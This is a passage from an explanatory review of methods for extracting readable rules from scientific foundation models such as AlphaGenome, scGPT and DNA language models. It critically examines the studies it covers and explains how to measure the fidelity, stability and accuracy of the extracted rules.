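For a single feature, μ(A) = f(A), the model's output when only A is present. For a pair,

μ(A, B) = f(A, B) − f(A) − f(B)

which is the part of the output that neither feature produces alone. Larger sets work in the same way. The relevance of a logical query is the sum of μ over all the sets for which the query is true. (Schnake and colleagues also allow the terms to have different weights.)

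This distinguishes the two cases in the earlier example of DNA binding sites, where deleting either site lowered the predicted activity from 10 to 5. The table gives the relevance of three queries, with outputs measured relative to the output when both sites are missing:

| Query | Sites act separately | Sites act as a pair |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| A AND NOT B | 5 | 0 |
| A AND B | 0 | 5 |

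The first row is what an importance map shows, and it is the same in both cases. The other two rows tell them apart.

The user can choose the queries or let the program search for the one that best matches the pattern of contributions. The main obstacle is the number of sets, which doubles with each additional feature. An average molecule in Mutagenicity has about 30 atoms and more than a billion possible sets. Schnake and colleagues compute contributions only for sets of up to four features, which leaves about 32,000 sets for such a molecule. This limit would miss an effect that depends on all six atoms of a benzene ring, unless the user treats the ring as one feature.

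Deleting atoms also produces incomplete molecules unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output for them may be meaningless. Schnake and colleagues offer a second way to calculate the contributions, by tracing the prediction back through the network's layers along chains of atoms. This avoids the unrealistic inputs, but the contributions then depend on the method used to divide the prediction among the chains.

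They tested the approach on malondialdehyde, a nine-atom molecule in which a hydrogen atom can move from one oxygen to the other. They trained SchNet, a graph network that predicts molecular energies, on this molecule and tracked the relevance of different queries as the hydrogen moved. They compared these relevances with the Lennard-Jones potential, a simple formula for how the energy between two atoms depends on their distance. The relevance of "oxygen AND hydrogen" closely followed this formula for both oxygens, while the relevance of either oxygen alone did not.

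This agrees with chemical intuition, since the reaction consists of breaking one oxygen–hydrogen bond and forming another. But any score that depends mainly on the distance between the two atoms might follow the formula fairly well. The formula is also a rough standard, because chemists normally use it for atoms that are not bonded to each other. The experiment is therefore evidence that the network relies on the pair, but not that it has learned the pair's correct energy.

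Local results can also suggest a global rule to test. Schnake and colleagues applied their search to a language model that judges whether film reviews are positive, using 36 sentences of the form "A but B". The best queries usually included words from B and excluded words from A, which suggested that the model largely ignores everything before "but". They then gave the model only B from 410 such sentences, and its accuracy barely changed, from 84.63% to 84.39%. Counting how often the model changed its answer would have tested the rule's fidelity more directly, because accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change.

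## Extracting rules from DNA and single-cell models

DNA has few ready-made parts like the rings and nitro groups that chemists use to describe molecules. It is a string of four letters (A, C, G and T), and a stretch of it may matter because of its sequence, its position or its distance from another stretch. Anyone who wants a readable rule about DNA therefore has to look for the variables as well as the rule. Single-cell data record how active each gene is in each cell, so each variable is a named gene, but there are thousands of them.

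Researchers have tried to extract rules from these models in two ways. The first is to fit a readable model to the foundation model's predictions, as in the previous sections. The second is to copy part of the foundation model's weights and use them as a standalone algorithm.

### Writing DNA features as small programs

*SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that turns DNA or RNA sequences into a table of readable features and fits simple models to the table. The paper mostly applies the program to laboratory data, but one case study uses predictions from AlphaGenome.

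SeqMaestro can use three kinds of feature. A positional feature records whether a given letter is at a given position, so a sequence of 256 letters has 1,024 of them. A pattern-based feature counts how often a short string such as TAAT occurs in the sequence, and there are 5,460 possible strings of one to six letters. A programmatic feature is the output of a short Python function, which can compare two regions, measure the distance between two strings or combine several conditions.

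One such function computes how common the pair CG is compared with chance:

CpG ratio = (number of CG pairs × sequence length) / (number of Cs × number of Gs)

A 200-letter sequence with 40 Cs, 50 Gs and 5 CG pairs has half as many CG pairs as expected by chance, because 5 × 200 / (40 × 50) = 0.5. A short rule about single positions could not express this ratio.

There are too many possible functions to list, so a language model proposes them (GPT-5.4 in the published case studies). It can write a single batch from a task description and a sample of the training sequences. It can also work in rounds, five by default, with feedback after each round on which features the fitted model used. For decision trees, it can propose new features at every branch, based on the sequences that reach that branch.

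SeqMaestro tests whether features are useful without relying on the language model's judgment. It runs each function on the sequences and uses the results as inputs to several kinds of readable model: sparse sums, decision trees, PySR equations and additive models, which add up one curve per feature. It then repeats every fit with shuffled labels to measure how much apparent signal the procedure finds in noise. This control matters because language models are good at making a feature sound biological. In an optional step, a language model rates how interesting each feature would be if it were real. Saveliev and colleagues note that the rating depends more on a feature's wording than on whether the feature came from real or shuffled labels.

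A language model might also just recall published biology, so users can hide from it what the data are about. In the AlphaGenome study, which compares DNA from the brain and the limbs, the language model was not given the names of the tissues. When Saveliev and colleagues repeated the comparison with the tissues named, the AUROC changed by no more than 0.01.

### Ten features and three tests

A fitted model may use hundreds of features, so SeqMaestro cuts each model down to ten. It removes every feature that the model does not use, then repeatedly drops the weakest quarter and refits. Once 30 features remain, it drops one at a time until ten are left.

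It then tests the features in three tiers. Tier 1 measures stability. SeqMaestro repeats the selection on 100 random halves of the data and counts how often each feature comes back. A formula limits how many features should pass by luck, meaning features that the procedure would pick no more often than a random choice would:

expected number of lucky features ≤ q² / ((2τ − 1) × p)

p is the number of candidates, q is the average number selected each time, and τ is the share of halves in which a feature must appear. With 1,000 candidates, ten selections and a threshold of 75%, the limit is 100 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.2. With 20 candidates, the limit is 10, which offers no protection.

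Tier 2 checks whether each feature on its own is associated with the label in hold-out sequences, which were not used for fitting, and compares the result with 100,000 random shuffles of the labels. Tier 3 removes a feature from the ten-feature model, refits the model and checks whether the hold-out error rises. A useful feature can fail this test if another feature carries nearly the same information, so SeqMaestro also tests each group of closely correlated features as a whole.

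Two controls check the tests themselves. No feature should pass when the labels are shuffled, and when artificial labels are computed from five known features, those five should rank highest.

Even a feature that passes every test may only be a proxy for something else, as x2 was for x1 in the earlier example. Saveliev and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot rule this out.

### What ten features explain about AlphaGenome

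The AlphaGenome study starts from 8,684 stretches of human DNA, each 256 letters long. According to laboratory measurements, half are accessible to proteins in the embryonic brain and half in the embryonic limbs. Saveliev and colleagues chose stretches that were accessible in only one of the two tissues and left out those near the start of a known gene. They also matched the two groups on share of Gs and Cs and CpG ratio, so that a rule based on these alone could not succeed.

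The best ten-feature model, a sparse sum, distinguished brain from limb with a hold-out AUROC of 0.742. This score measures how accurately the model predicts laboratory labels. It does not measure how well the rule explains AlphaGenome, which played no part in the result.

Several of the features that pointed to the brain contain TAAT, including CAATTA and pairs of TAAT-like sites 10 to 30 letters apart. These resemble the binding sites of homeodomain proteins, a family of transcription factors (proteins that bind DNA and turn genes up or down). Another, ACAAAG, resembles the binding site of the SOX family. The features that pointed to the limbs, such as CCAA and AAAC, were too short to match to one family. DNA has two strands, and AAAC on one strand reads as GTTT on the other, but the model counts them as separate features. It does the same with ACAAAG and CTTTGT, so the ten features describe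 only eight distinct patterns.

The rule ranks about a quarter of brain–limb pairs the wrong way round. Other models fitted to the same labels give an idea of what it misses:

| Model | DNA available to it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ten readable features | 256 letters | 0.742 |
| Readable model before the cut to ten | 256 letters | 0.831 |
| Boosted trees (not readable) | 256 letters | 0.833 |
| Ten AlphaGenome predictions | 16,384 letters | 0.888 |
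| All 1,617 AlphaGenome predictions of protein binding | 16,384 letters | 0.949 |

Cutting the readable model to ten features lowered its performance by 0.09. Before the cut, it did as well as the boosted trees, so its simple form was not limiting it. The rest of the gap could come from the surrounding DNA, which only AlphaGenome receives as input, or from patterns within the 256 letters that AlphaGenome has learned and the features don't capture, but the comparison cannot separate these two explanations.

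None of the ten AlphaGenome predictions in the table concerned a homeodomain or SOX protein. Some were for general machinery, such as RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies genes, in nerve cells. Saveliev and colleagues conclude that the DNA features pointed more directly to proteins that might control the difference between tissues. This conclusion is reasonable, but a prediction of polymerase activity in nerve cells is close to the answer "brain", so selecting features for accuracy will favor it.

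Only the last part of the study extracts a rule from AlphaGenome itself. The rule approximates AlphaGenome's prediction of how much of an active form of RNA polymerase II is present at each stretch of DNA in neural cells. On held-out data, a sparse sum of ten features explained 17% of the variation in AlphaGenome's output (R² = 0.170), compared with 0.3% for a model based only on letter frequencies and 19.8% for boosted trees with all the features.

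Saveliev and colleagues point out that the rule achieves much of what the boosted trees do, but it still leaves out 83% of the variation in AlphaGenome's output. That output contains no measurement noise, so the missing variation must come from the 98% of the input DNA that the rule isn't given, from patterns in the central 256 letters that it doesn't use, or from both. A researcher could estimate each share by keeping those 256 letters fixed, changing the DNA around them and rerunning AlphaGenome.

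The selected features include TGACA and its reverse-strand form TGTCA, which resemble binding sites for MEIS proteins, and GGCAAC, which resembles half of a binding site for RFX proteins. Both protein families are involved in brain development. TGACAG, a longer version of the MEIS site, was the six-letter string most strongly associated with the predicted signal. The association held within the brain and limb groups separately, so it doesn't just reflect the difference between the tissues. But all these results come from natural sequences. Mutating the sites and running AlphaGenome on the altered DNA would show whether its prediction depends on them.

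PySR found a quite different rule for the same output:

log(1 + signal) = C/3.23 − A + exp(D + 1.07 − E) + 1.46

C is the CpG ratio in the middle of the sequence, and A is how much richer in As and Ts the ends are than the middle. D is the share of letter pairs in the middle that are GC, CG, AT or TA. E is the number of GGAA-like strings per letter, which resemble binding sites for another family, ETS. The formula has no term for MEIS or RFX sites. It also fits no better than the sparse sum, which had the highest R² of all the readable models. When two rules fit a model about equally badly and suggest different proteins, neither is good evidence of which proteins' binding sites affect the model's predictions.

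### Taking an algorithm out of scGPT

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, worked instead from the weights of scGPT, a transformer trained on the gene activity of single cells. Kendiukhov used part of the model to build a tool for studying how blood cells develop. Blood stem cells mature in steps along several branches, which lead to red blood cells, T cells, B cells and others. The tool places each cell on a map, where the distance between two cells should reflect the number of steps between their types.

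The method has three stages. The first copies matrices from scGPT's attention heads, the units that mix information between genes. There are eight heads in each of scGPT's 12 layers, and each supplies a matrix with 1,200 rows and 1,200 columns. Kendiukhov averaged heads from the early, middle and late layers and computed

f(x) = [xA_early − xA_mid ; xA_mid − xA_late]

Here x lists the activity of 1,200 genes in one cell, and each A is an averaged matrix. The result is 2,400 numbers that describe how the processing of the cell's data changes from layer to layer. This stage involves no training and never runs the cell's data through the full transformer.

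The second stage trains a small adaptor, which reduces the 2,400 numbers to ten:

z = W(f(x) − b)

The predicted distance between two cells is a constant, β, times the angle between their z vectors. If β is 2, two cells whose vectors are at right angles are about 3.1 steps apart. Training adjusts W and b so that these distances match target distances, with an extra term that rewards keeping enough information to reconstruct f(x). The targets come from an ontology, which is an expert-made chart of which blood cell types develop from which.

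In the third stage, small classifiers use the ten numbers for specific tasks, such as telling one kind of T cell from another.

Together, the formulas for the first two stages are equivalent to multiplying 1,200 gene values by a single matrix and adding a constant offset, which gives ten numbers. Principal component analysis, one of the methods Kendiukhov compares the tool with, has the same form. The tool differs in deriving the matrix's 12,000 entries partly from scGPT and partly from the ontology.

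### Compression and the four gene programs

Kendiukhov next looked for the smallest part of scGPT that would do the job. The table shows the size of each version and on how many of eight classification measures it did significantly worse than a larger version:

| Version | Size | Significantly worse on |
|---|---|---|
| Three averaged matrices | 17.5 MB | (reference) |
| One attention head | 5.9 MB | 0 of 8 |
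| One head, approximated with 64 factors | 0.73 MB | 5 of 8 |
| One head, approximated with 32 factors | 0.37 MB | 6 of 8 |
| 16 factors with 60 input and 60 output genes each | 0.12 MB | 7 of 8 |

The reduction from 17.5 to 0.73 MB therefore loses some performance. Only the step to 5.9 MB is well supported, and it shows that a single head in scGPT's second layer contains most of what the tool needs. The sizes themselves matter less, because after training anyone could store the combined matrix of 12,000 entries in about 0.05 MB without approximation.

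Kendiukhov tried to interpret the version with 64 factors. Each factor computes one weighted sum of the input genes and uses it to adjust a set of output genes. Kendiukhov removed the factors one at a time, leaving everything else unchanged, and measured how much classification performance dropped. Four factors accounted for 66.2% of the total drop. Their most heavily weighted genes matched known programs, such as those of monocytes and macrophages (cells that engulf microbes and debris) or the contrast between B cells and T cells.

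But the four factors alone are not enough. With only those four, accuracy in assigning cells to branches fell from 0.820 to 0.572. Some pairs and triples appear to do better on single tasks. One pair kept 94.9% of the full version's AUROC for telling monocytes from macrophages, and one triple kept 83.1% for telling apart the two main kinds of T cell, CD4 and CD8. These percentages overstate how much performance was kept, because chance alone gives an AUROC of 0.5. The triple scored 0.703 and the full version 0.846, so the triple kept only about 59% of the full version's advantage over chance.

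The programs are also less distinct than their names suggest. The factor labelled "branch routing" matched gene sets for macrophages, one type of T cell and granulocytes. Kendiukhov extracted a useful matrix with gene lists attached, but it falls short of a rule in the sense used here because a biologist could not check it by hand. The smallest version comes closest, since it is sparse and uses named genes, but it still has 1,920 weights and performs about as well as the simple baselines.

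The tests also don't measure fidelity, because they compare the tool's predictions with cell labels rather than with scGPT's own output. On six of eight measures, the tool did significantly better than a larger classifier trained on scGPT's full internal representation. This improvement is useful in practice, but it makes the tool a poor stand-in for scGPT.

### How strong is the ordering result?

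The main claim for the tool is that it puts cells in developmental order better than established methods. Kendiukhov tested this on 88 splits of the data, each with some donors held out. The score was the rank correlation, within each held-out donor, between the tool's ordering of the cells and the depth of their cell types in the ontology. The tool averaged 0.439, compared with 0.331 for Palantir, the best of seven other methods.

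These averages ignore the sign of the correlation. An ordering can come out backwards, with mature cells first, and Kendiukhov counts a correlation of −0.3 as 0.3. This is defensible because the direction is arbitrary for many methods, but it means that even a random ordering would score above zero. With the signs kept, the tool's average falls to 0.249, and it gets the direction right 71% of the time. Its average is still the highest, since those of the other methods are all close to zero or negative.

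A larger concern is that the tool was trained on the same ontology that provides the right answers. Palantir and most of the other methods did not use it. The test cells were new, but they came from the same atlas as the training cells, and probably from many of the same donors. The splits don't prevent this overlap, because Kendiukhov had already trained the adaptor. The training also favored the kind of ordering that the test rewards. The version that scored 0.439 was also trained to classify developmental stages directly. Another version used the same scGPT matrices with an adaptor trained only on averages over groups of cells. It scored 0.235, lower than all seven other methods. How the adaptor is trained therefore matters at least as much as the scGPT matrices. A fairer baseline would train the same adaptor on the raw gene values with the same ontology, which none of the seven methods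 does.

The corrected p-values are below one in a million, but Kendiukhov acknowledges that the 88 splits are far from independent because they reuse only 15 test donors.

An automated system of AI agents proposed and tested dozens of hypotheses about scGPT's internal geometry, and the one about blood development was the first to pass every preset threshold. Testing many hypotheses makes a lucky success more likely, but luck probably doesn't explain this result, which had a p-value of 0.0005. If 50 independent hypotheses were all false, at least one would have a p-value that low about 2.5% of the time. Kendiukhov also tried the method on other data, and it passed on new cells from the same atlas and on a separate set of immune cells, but failed on a small set of lung cells.

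Results on classification were mixed:

| Measure | Extracted tool | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| CD4 or CD8 T cell (AUROC) | 0.867 | 0.849 (scVI) |
| Monocyte or macrophage (AUROC) | 0.951 | 0.947 (diffusion pseudotime) |
| Branch (balanced accuracy) | 0.828 | 0.826 (raw gene values) |
| Branch (F1) | 0.584 | 0.621 (Palantir) |
| Stage (balanced accuracy) | 0.552 | 0.567 (raw gene values) |
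| Stage (F1) | 0.216 | 0.242 (Palantir) |

A simple classifier on raw gene values comes close to the tool on some measures and beats it on stage accuracy. scGPT seems to contain usable information about blood development, much of it in one attention head. It is still unclear how much scGPT adds to what the ontology and the raw data already provide.

### Do single-cell models know which genes control which?

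Many biologists want rules that describe which gene switches on another, not just which genes are active together in a T cell. Some have tried to read these rules from a model's attention weights, on the theory that when the model processes a gene, it attends to the genes that regulate it.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability*, tested this idea on scGPT and a similar model, Geneformer. The main test used experiments in which biologists had turned down one gene at a time and recorded which others changed. Across 280 experiments, Geneformer's attention identified the affected genes with an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.703 for ordinary correlation between the genes' activity. In a similar test, a gene's variance scored 0.881, even though it doesn't depend on which gene was turned down.

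Variance does so well because some genes respond to almost any disturbance. Kendiukhov combined three simple properties of each gene (its average activity, its variance and how often it goes undetected) in one model, which scored 0.895. Adding attention lowered the score by 0.0004. In a line of retinal cells, attention did better than correlation (0.747 against 0.658), but again added almost nothing to the simple properties.

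Kendiukhov also switched off the 50 of Geneformer's 324 attention heads that best matched a database of known regulatory links. This had no significant effect on the score, while switching off 20 random heads lowered it slightly, from 0.704 to 0.697.

Kendiukhov ran the switching-off experiments only on Geneformer and had no positive control, meaning a case in which the procedure recovers regulation known to be there. The results also cover only attention and a few other components of the models. They don't contradict the blood-cell study, which used different matrices and concerned cell types. They do suggest that it is safer to conclude that the genes on a list from such a model are active together than that some control others.

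Methods that don't rely on attention give a more favourable picture of what these models use. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, traced cell-type predictions by scGPT and a second model, Cell2Sentence, back to the input genes. The genes that contributed most included known markers of the cell type far more often than expected by chance, and more often than the most active genes did.

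They also used the logical queries of Schnake and colleagues to study closely related blood cells that share two marker genes. They compared "shared markers" with "shared markers AND NOT any other gene". The first query often had substantial relevance, but the second had almost none. This means the markers affect the prediction mainly in combination with other genes, which a rule that lists markers with fixed weights would miss.

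Marker genes identify a cell type but don't necessarily control it. To test for regulation, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues simulated cells with 128 genes and a fully known regulatory network, trained scGPT on them, and compared the traced contributions with the true network. The conclusions depended strongly on the choice of reference network, baseline and null model. This makes such results hard to interpret in real cells, where nobody knows the full network.

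### DNA models that count letters

A DNA language model learns to predict missing or upcoming letters. Researchers often score a whole sequence by the probability the model gives it, assuming that working sequences get higher probabilities than broken ones. In *The Mechanistic Invariance Test*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) checked whether such scores follow a well-understood rule in the bacterium *E. coli*.

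Many of its promoters contain the strings TTGACA and TATAAT, about 17 letters apart. A mutation in TATAAT weakens the promoter, but other elements can make up for it, including a stretch rich in As and Ts. That stretch helps only if it lies before TTGACA. Cheng and Zhang built broken promoters, repaired ones, and scrambled ones in which the helpful stretch was in the wrong place. The table shows how often each of five language models gave the repaired promoter the higher score, with 50% being chance:

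| Model | Repaired above broken | Repaired above scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | 63% | 48% |
| Evo2-1B | 60% | 46% |
| Nucleotide Transformer | 54% | 40% |
| GROVER | 52% | 52% |
| Caduceus | 49% | 42% |
| Hand-built model with positions | 100% | 98% |
| Hand-built model without positions | 63% | 56% |

None of the language models reliably distinguished a repaired promoter from a scrambled one. HyenaDNA, the only one significantly better than chance in the first column, did about as well as a hand-built model that ignores position. The scores instead followed the share of As and Ts. When Cheng and Zhang raised that share from 30% to 80%, the scores of the three models they tested also rose, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96.

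These scores could easily yield the rule that more As and Ts mean a higher score. Like the chloride rule in the first section, this rule would describe the model accurately but would be wrong about nature.

The test is narrower than its title suggests. Most of the sequences are artificial, and all are 100 letters long. HyenaDNA, GROVER and the version of Nucleotide Transformer used here were trained on the human genome, although Cheng and Zhang describe GROVER as a bacterial model. Their failure to capture the rules of *E. coli* is therefore unsurprising. The result for Evo2-1B is more informative because that model was trained on many species. Cheng and Zhang also report that composition matters 46 times as much as position, but that figure is for HyenaDNA alone, and it compares a huge change in composition with moving a single element. The hand-built model, which has only about 100 parameters,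 succeeds because its designers wrote the promoter rules into it. Its score shows that the test can be solved, but doesn't show that a small model would learn the rules from data.

### Predictable DNA and regulatory DNA

To find which stretches of human DNA regulate a gene, researchers can mask each stretch and measure how much the model's output near the start of the gene changes. For a language model, that output is again the probability of the letters. Baranwal, Baranwal and Tandon (2026), in *The Dark Regulome*, point out that masking a stretch can lower this probability simply because the stretch helped the model predict neighbouring letters. Human DNA contains many repeated sequences that are easy to predict and may not regulate anything.

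Researchers masked 30,448 stretches of DNA around 92 genes in the inputs to Caduceus, HyenaDNA and Enformer. Unlike the other two, Enformer learned to predict laboratory readings, as AlphaGenome did. The Caduceus results at first looked like a discovery, because some of the largest effects came from repeated sequences near genes that help nerve cells connect.

Baranwal and colleagues then fitted a simple surrogate with six features: the stretch's share of Gs and Cs, its length, its distance from the gene, and whether it belonged to each of three known categories. The surrogate's AUROC for identifying the 10% of stretches with the largest effects was 0.985 for Caduceus, 0.945 for HyenaDNA, and 0.818 for Enformer. The 0.985 is a higher fidelity score than most in the earlier sections, but the rule behind it amounts to little more than that long stretches close to the gene have large effects.

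Length explained most of the differences between categories of stretch. Some categories had effects 12 times as large as others, but the effect per letter was the same to within about 2.5%. One likely reason is that the score covers the 10,000 letters on either side of the gene's start. Masking a stretch in that region therefore also masks letters that count towards the score, and a longer stretch masks more of them.

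Baranwal and colleagues adjusted for length, distance and two measures of composition, then checked whether the remaining effects were related to known regulatory elements. The correlations were close to zero for Caduceus (−0.018) and HyenaDNA (0.015). For Enformer the correlation was −0.100, which they interpret as a small regulatory signal. The negative sign is puzzling, because it implies that known regulatory elements had slightly smaller remaining effects than other stretches of DNA. The correlation also falls short of the minimum of 0.15 they had set in advance for a regulatory interpretation.

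More encouragingly, the 100 stretches with the largest effects in each model were 3.3 times as likely as randomly chosen ones to contain a genetic variant linked to the same gene's activity in the brain. However, this comparison is lenient, because longer stretches have more room for variants, and variants close to a gene are more likely to affect it. A stricter comparison would use random stretches of similar length and distance from the gene.

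These findings apply mainly to language models that score DNA by its probability. AlphaGenome learned from laboratory readings, so the findings don't show that it lacks regulatory logic. But a rule extracted from it could still describe something as simple as length or composition. SeqMaestro's letter-frequency baseline addresses part of this risk, and its R² of 0.003 shows that overall composition explains almost none of AlphaGenome's polymerase signal in the brain and limb sequences.

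## Measuring fidelity, stability and readability

The surrogate for Caduceus had an AUROC of 0.985, while the ten-feature rule for AlphaGenome explained 17% of the variation in that model's output. These figures are on different scales, so we cannot compare them directly. Neither figure measures whether a second extraction would return the same rule or whether a biologist could use the rule.

### Agreement on classes

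For yes-or-no predictions, the simplest measure of fidelity is agreement, the share of inputs for which the rule and the model give the same answer. Agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose a model predicts whether 1,000 molecules are active against a disease, and a rule tries to reproduce its answers:

| | Rule: active | Rule: inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
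| Model: active | 850 | 30 | 880 |
| Model: inactive | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

If an extracted rule and the model both call 850 of 1,000 molecules active and 60 inactive, they agree on 91%. But a rule that calls every molecule active would agree with the model on 88%, so the extracted rule gains only three percentage points over one that uses no chemical information.

Class-balanced agreement gives both of the model's classes the same weight:

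balanced agreement = (850/880 + 60/120) / 2 = (96.6% + 50%) / 2 = 73%

On this measure, "always active" scores 50%. Cohen's kappa instead subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement we would expect if we shuffled the rule's "active" and "inactive" answers among the molecules at random. In the example, p_e = 0.88 × 0.91 + 0.12 × 0.09 = 0.812, so κ = (0.91 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812) = 0.52. The rule "always active" has a kappa of 0, and a perfect match has a kappa of 1.

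Like AUROC, kappa can measure either accuracy or fidelity. *Comparison of symbolic regression algorithms in Star/galaxy/quasar separation* (2026) uses it to measure accuracy, by comparing an equation's classifications with the true labels.

Kappa also depends on how common each class is. If the model called 99% of molecules active and the rule matched the same share of each class as before, kappa would fall from 0.52 to 0.19, while balanced agreement would stay at 73%. Publishing the whole table is therefore best, because readers can calculate any of these measures from it. They can also see how far to trust each of the rule's answers. When this rule calls a molecule inactive, the model agrees only 67% of the time (60 out of 90).

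### Numbers and probabilities

For numerical outputs, the usual measure is explained variance:

R² = 1 − Σ(m − s)² / Σ(m − m̄)²

Here m is the model's output for one input, s is the rule's output, and m̄ is the model's average output. A rule that always outputs m̄ has an R² of 0. R² depends on both the rule's errors and the spread of the model's outputs. A rule with a typical error of 0.5 has an R² of 0.99 if the outputs have a standard deviation of 5, but only 0.31 if the standard deviation is 0.6. A researcher can therefore raise R² by testing the rule on a wider range of inputs, so papers should also report the error in the original units.

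Correlation is a weaker test because it ignores scale and offset. A rule that gives twice the model's output plus three correlates perfectly with the model, although its numbers are wrong.

If the model outputs probabilities, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the rule's probabilities are from the model's:

KL = Σ p log(p / q), summed over the classes

Here p is the model's probability for a class and q is the rule's. The divergence is 0 if they match exactly. Suppose the model gives a molecule a 0.9 probability of being active:

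| Rule's probability of "active" | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 0.9999 | 0.60 |
| 1 | infinite |

Agreement would score all five rules equally, because they all give "active" the higher probability. KL divergence heavily penalises a rule that is much more certain than the model. Logical formulas output only yes or no, so their divergence is infinite whenever the model is less than certain. One solution is to attach a probability to each branch of the rule, such as the model's average prediction for the molecules in that branch.

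### What fidelity implies about accuracy

A rule that closely matches an accurate model must itself be fairly accurate, and for two classes we can work out the limits. Let a be the model's accuracy, f the rule's fidelity, and x the share of inputs on which the model is right and the rule agrees with it. All inputs fall into four groups:

| | Rule agrees with model | Rule disagrees with model |
|---|---|---|
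| Model right | x | a − x |
| Model wrong | f − x | 1 − a − f + x |

With two classes, the rule is right if it agrees with a right answer or disagrees with a wrong one. Adding those two groups gives

rule's accuracy = 1 − a − f + 2x

No group can be smaller than zero, so x is at least a + f − 1 and at most the smaller of a and f. Substituting these values gives

a + f − 1 ≤ rule's accuracy ≤ 1 − |a − f|

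If the model is right 90% of the time and the rule matches it 95% of the time, the rule's accuracy is between 85% and 95%. It is 85% if the rule departs from the model only where the model is right, and 95% if it departs only where the model is wrong. (The limits also hold for more than two classes, although the formula for the exact accuracy doesn't.)

The same reasoning gives limits on fidelity when a study reports only the accuracies of the network and the rules. *From MLPs to Logic* (Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, 2026) extracts logical rules from two small medical networks. It defines fidelity as agreement between the rules and the network, but its main results are accuracies. For breast cancer, the network was right 94% of the time and the final rules 92%, so the two agreed on between 86% and 98% of patients. For diabetes, the accuracies were 77% and 73%, so despite their similar accuracy,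 the two could have agreed on as few as 50% of patients or as many as 96%.

Numerical predictions have similar limits. If the model's typical error (the root mean square) is E and the rule typically differs from the model by D, the rule's typical error is between |E − D| and E + D.

A surrogate can have a high R² against a network's predictions and still miss what makes the network worth using. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The surrogate had a fidelity score of 0.92 but predicted the actual costs poorly. A network may outperform a linear model because of a few curves and interactions that account for little of the variation in its predictions, and a linear surrogate misses these.

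### Harder tests of fidelity

A fair test of a rule requires inputs that weren't used to fit it. Data held out from the network's training may have been used to fit the rule. *CORTEX* (2025), which presents a method for extracting rules when some classes are rare, trains its networks on 70% of the data and fits the surrogates to the networks' predictions on the test data. A fair test of those surrogates would need a third set.

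Held-out inputs from the same range may also be too easy a test. For x between 0 and 1, sin(x) and x − x³/6 differ by less than 0.01, so a test in that range would hardly distinguish them. At x = 3, they give 0.14 and −1.5. This is another reason to report fidelity separately for out-of-range inputs.

An average can also hide poor fidelity on a small group. Stan and colleagues warn that global surrogates may fail to capture minority cases, and recommend measuring fidelity within each group. For example, a rule that agrees with the model on 95% of molecules could disagree with it on every molecule in a chemical family that makes up the other 5%.

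None of these tests shows that the model follows the same steps as the rule. For a rule about one part of a network, a researcher can substitute the rule for that part and measure how much the whole network's performance suffers. The damage means little without a comparison:

share kept = 1 − (damage from substituting the rule) / (damage from removing the part)

By this measure, the equations that SymTorch substituted for one layer of a language model kept only about a fifth of the layer's contribution.

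*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) combines several of these tests. Tabular foundation models predict missing entries in a table from its other rows and columns. A rule has to meet four conditions to count as a faithful surrogate for one:

- The correlation between the rule's outputs and the model's must be at least 0.85.
- The rule's accuracy must be within three percentage points of the model's.
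- Kappa on held-out data must be at least 0.8.
- The rule must also pass an intervention test inside the network, which is meant to exclude rules that track the model's outputs but rely on machinery they don't name.

The kappa condition detects rules that are as accurate as the model but get different cases right. It is also fairly strict. To meet it, the rule for active molecules would need to agree with the model on about 96% of them, instead of 91%, if it still called 910 active. However, the study averages kappa over 49 datasets, so a rule could pass overall and fail badly on a few of them.

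A rule can meet one condition but not another. On problems with ten classes, one candidate rule for the model TabPFNv2 passed the intervention test but had a correlation of only 0.71 to 0.76. The rule may well identify a part of the network that matters without describing the whole prediction.

### Fidelity at each level of complexity

A single fidelity score also depends on how large the researcher allowed the rule to be. A curve of fidelity against complexity is more informative, especially if it includes new inputs. In this made-up example, decision trees of different depths imitate the model of active molecules:

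| Depth of tree | Agreement on inputs used for fitting | Agreement on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always "active") | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 94% | 93% |
| 6 | 98% | 92% |

The deepest tree scores best on the inputs used to fit it, but part of its structure results from chance features of that sample. A researcher can often fix this by running the model on more inputs.

The curve also makes comparisons between methods fairer. One method may be better with three conditions and another with ten, so the result of a comparison at a single size can depend on the size chosen. Adding the fidelity of an unreadable surrogate fitted to the same variables, like the boosted trees in the AlphaGenome study, helps show how much of the rule's shortfall in fidelity comes from keeping it short.

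### Extracting the rule again

Stability is easiest to measure by repeating the extraction. The extracted rules may change with the random seed used in the search, the sample of inputs, or retraining of the network. A researcher explaining one particular foundation model can keep the network fixed and vary only the seed and the sample.

A simple way to compare two rules is the Jaccard similarity of their variables, which is the number of variables the rules share divided by the number that appear in either rule. If one rule uses rings, nitro groups and mass, and another uses rings, nitro groups and charge, the similarity is 2/4 = 0.5.

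Rules with different variables may still give almost the same answers, so counting how often they disagree is also useful. Two rules that each match the model on 95% of inputs can disagree on up to 10%. If they disagree on far fewer, they make mostly the same mistakes and may differ mainly in wording.

Decision trees are particularly unstable, because a small change in the data can alter an early split and everything below it. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, use the network to label new inputs, as TREPAN does, and test whether there are enough examples for a refitted tree to choose the same split with high probability.

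A rough calculation shows that the better split is chosen more reliably when there are more examples. Suppose splitting on molecular mass is better than splitting on charge by an average of 0.01 per example, but the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 across examples. With 1,000 examples, the average has a standard error of 0.5/√1,000 = 0.016, and the better split is chosen only about 74% of the time. With 10,000 examples, the standard error is 0.005 and the better split is chosen about 98% of the time.

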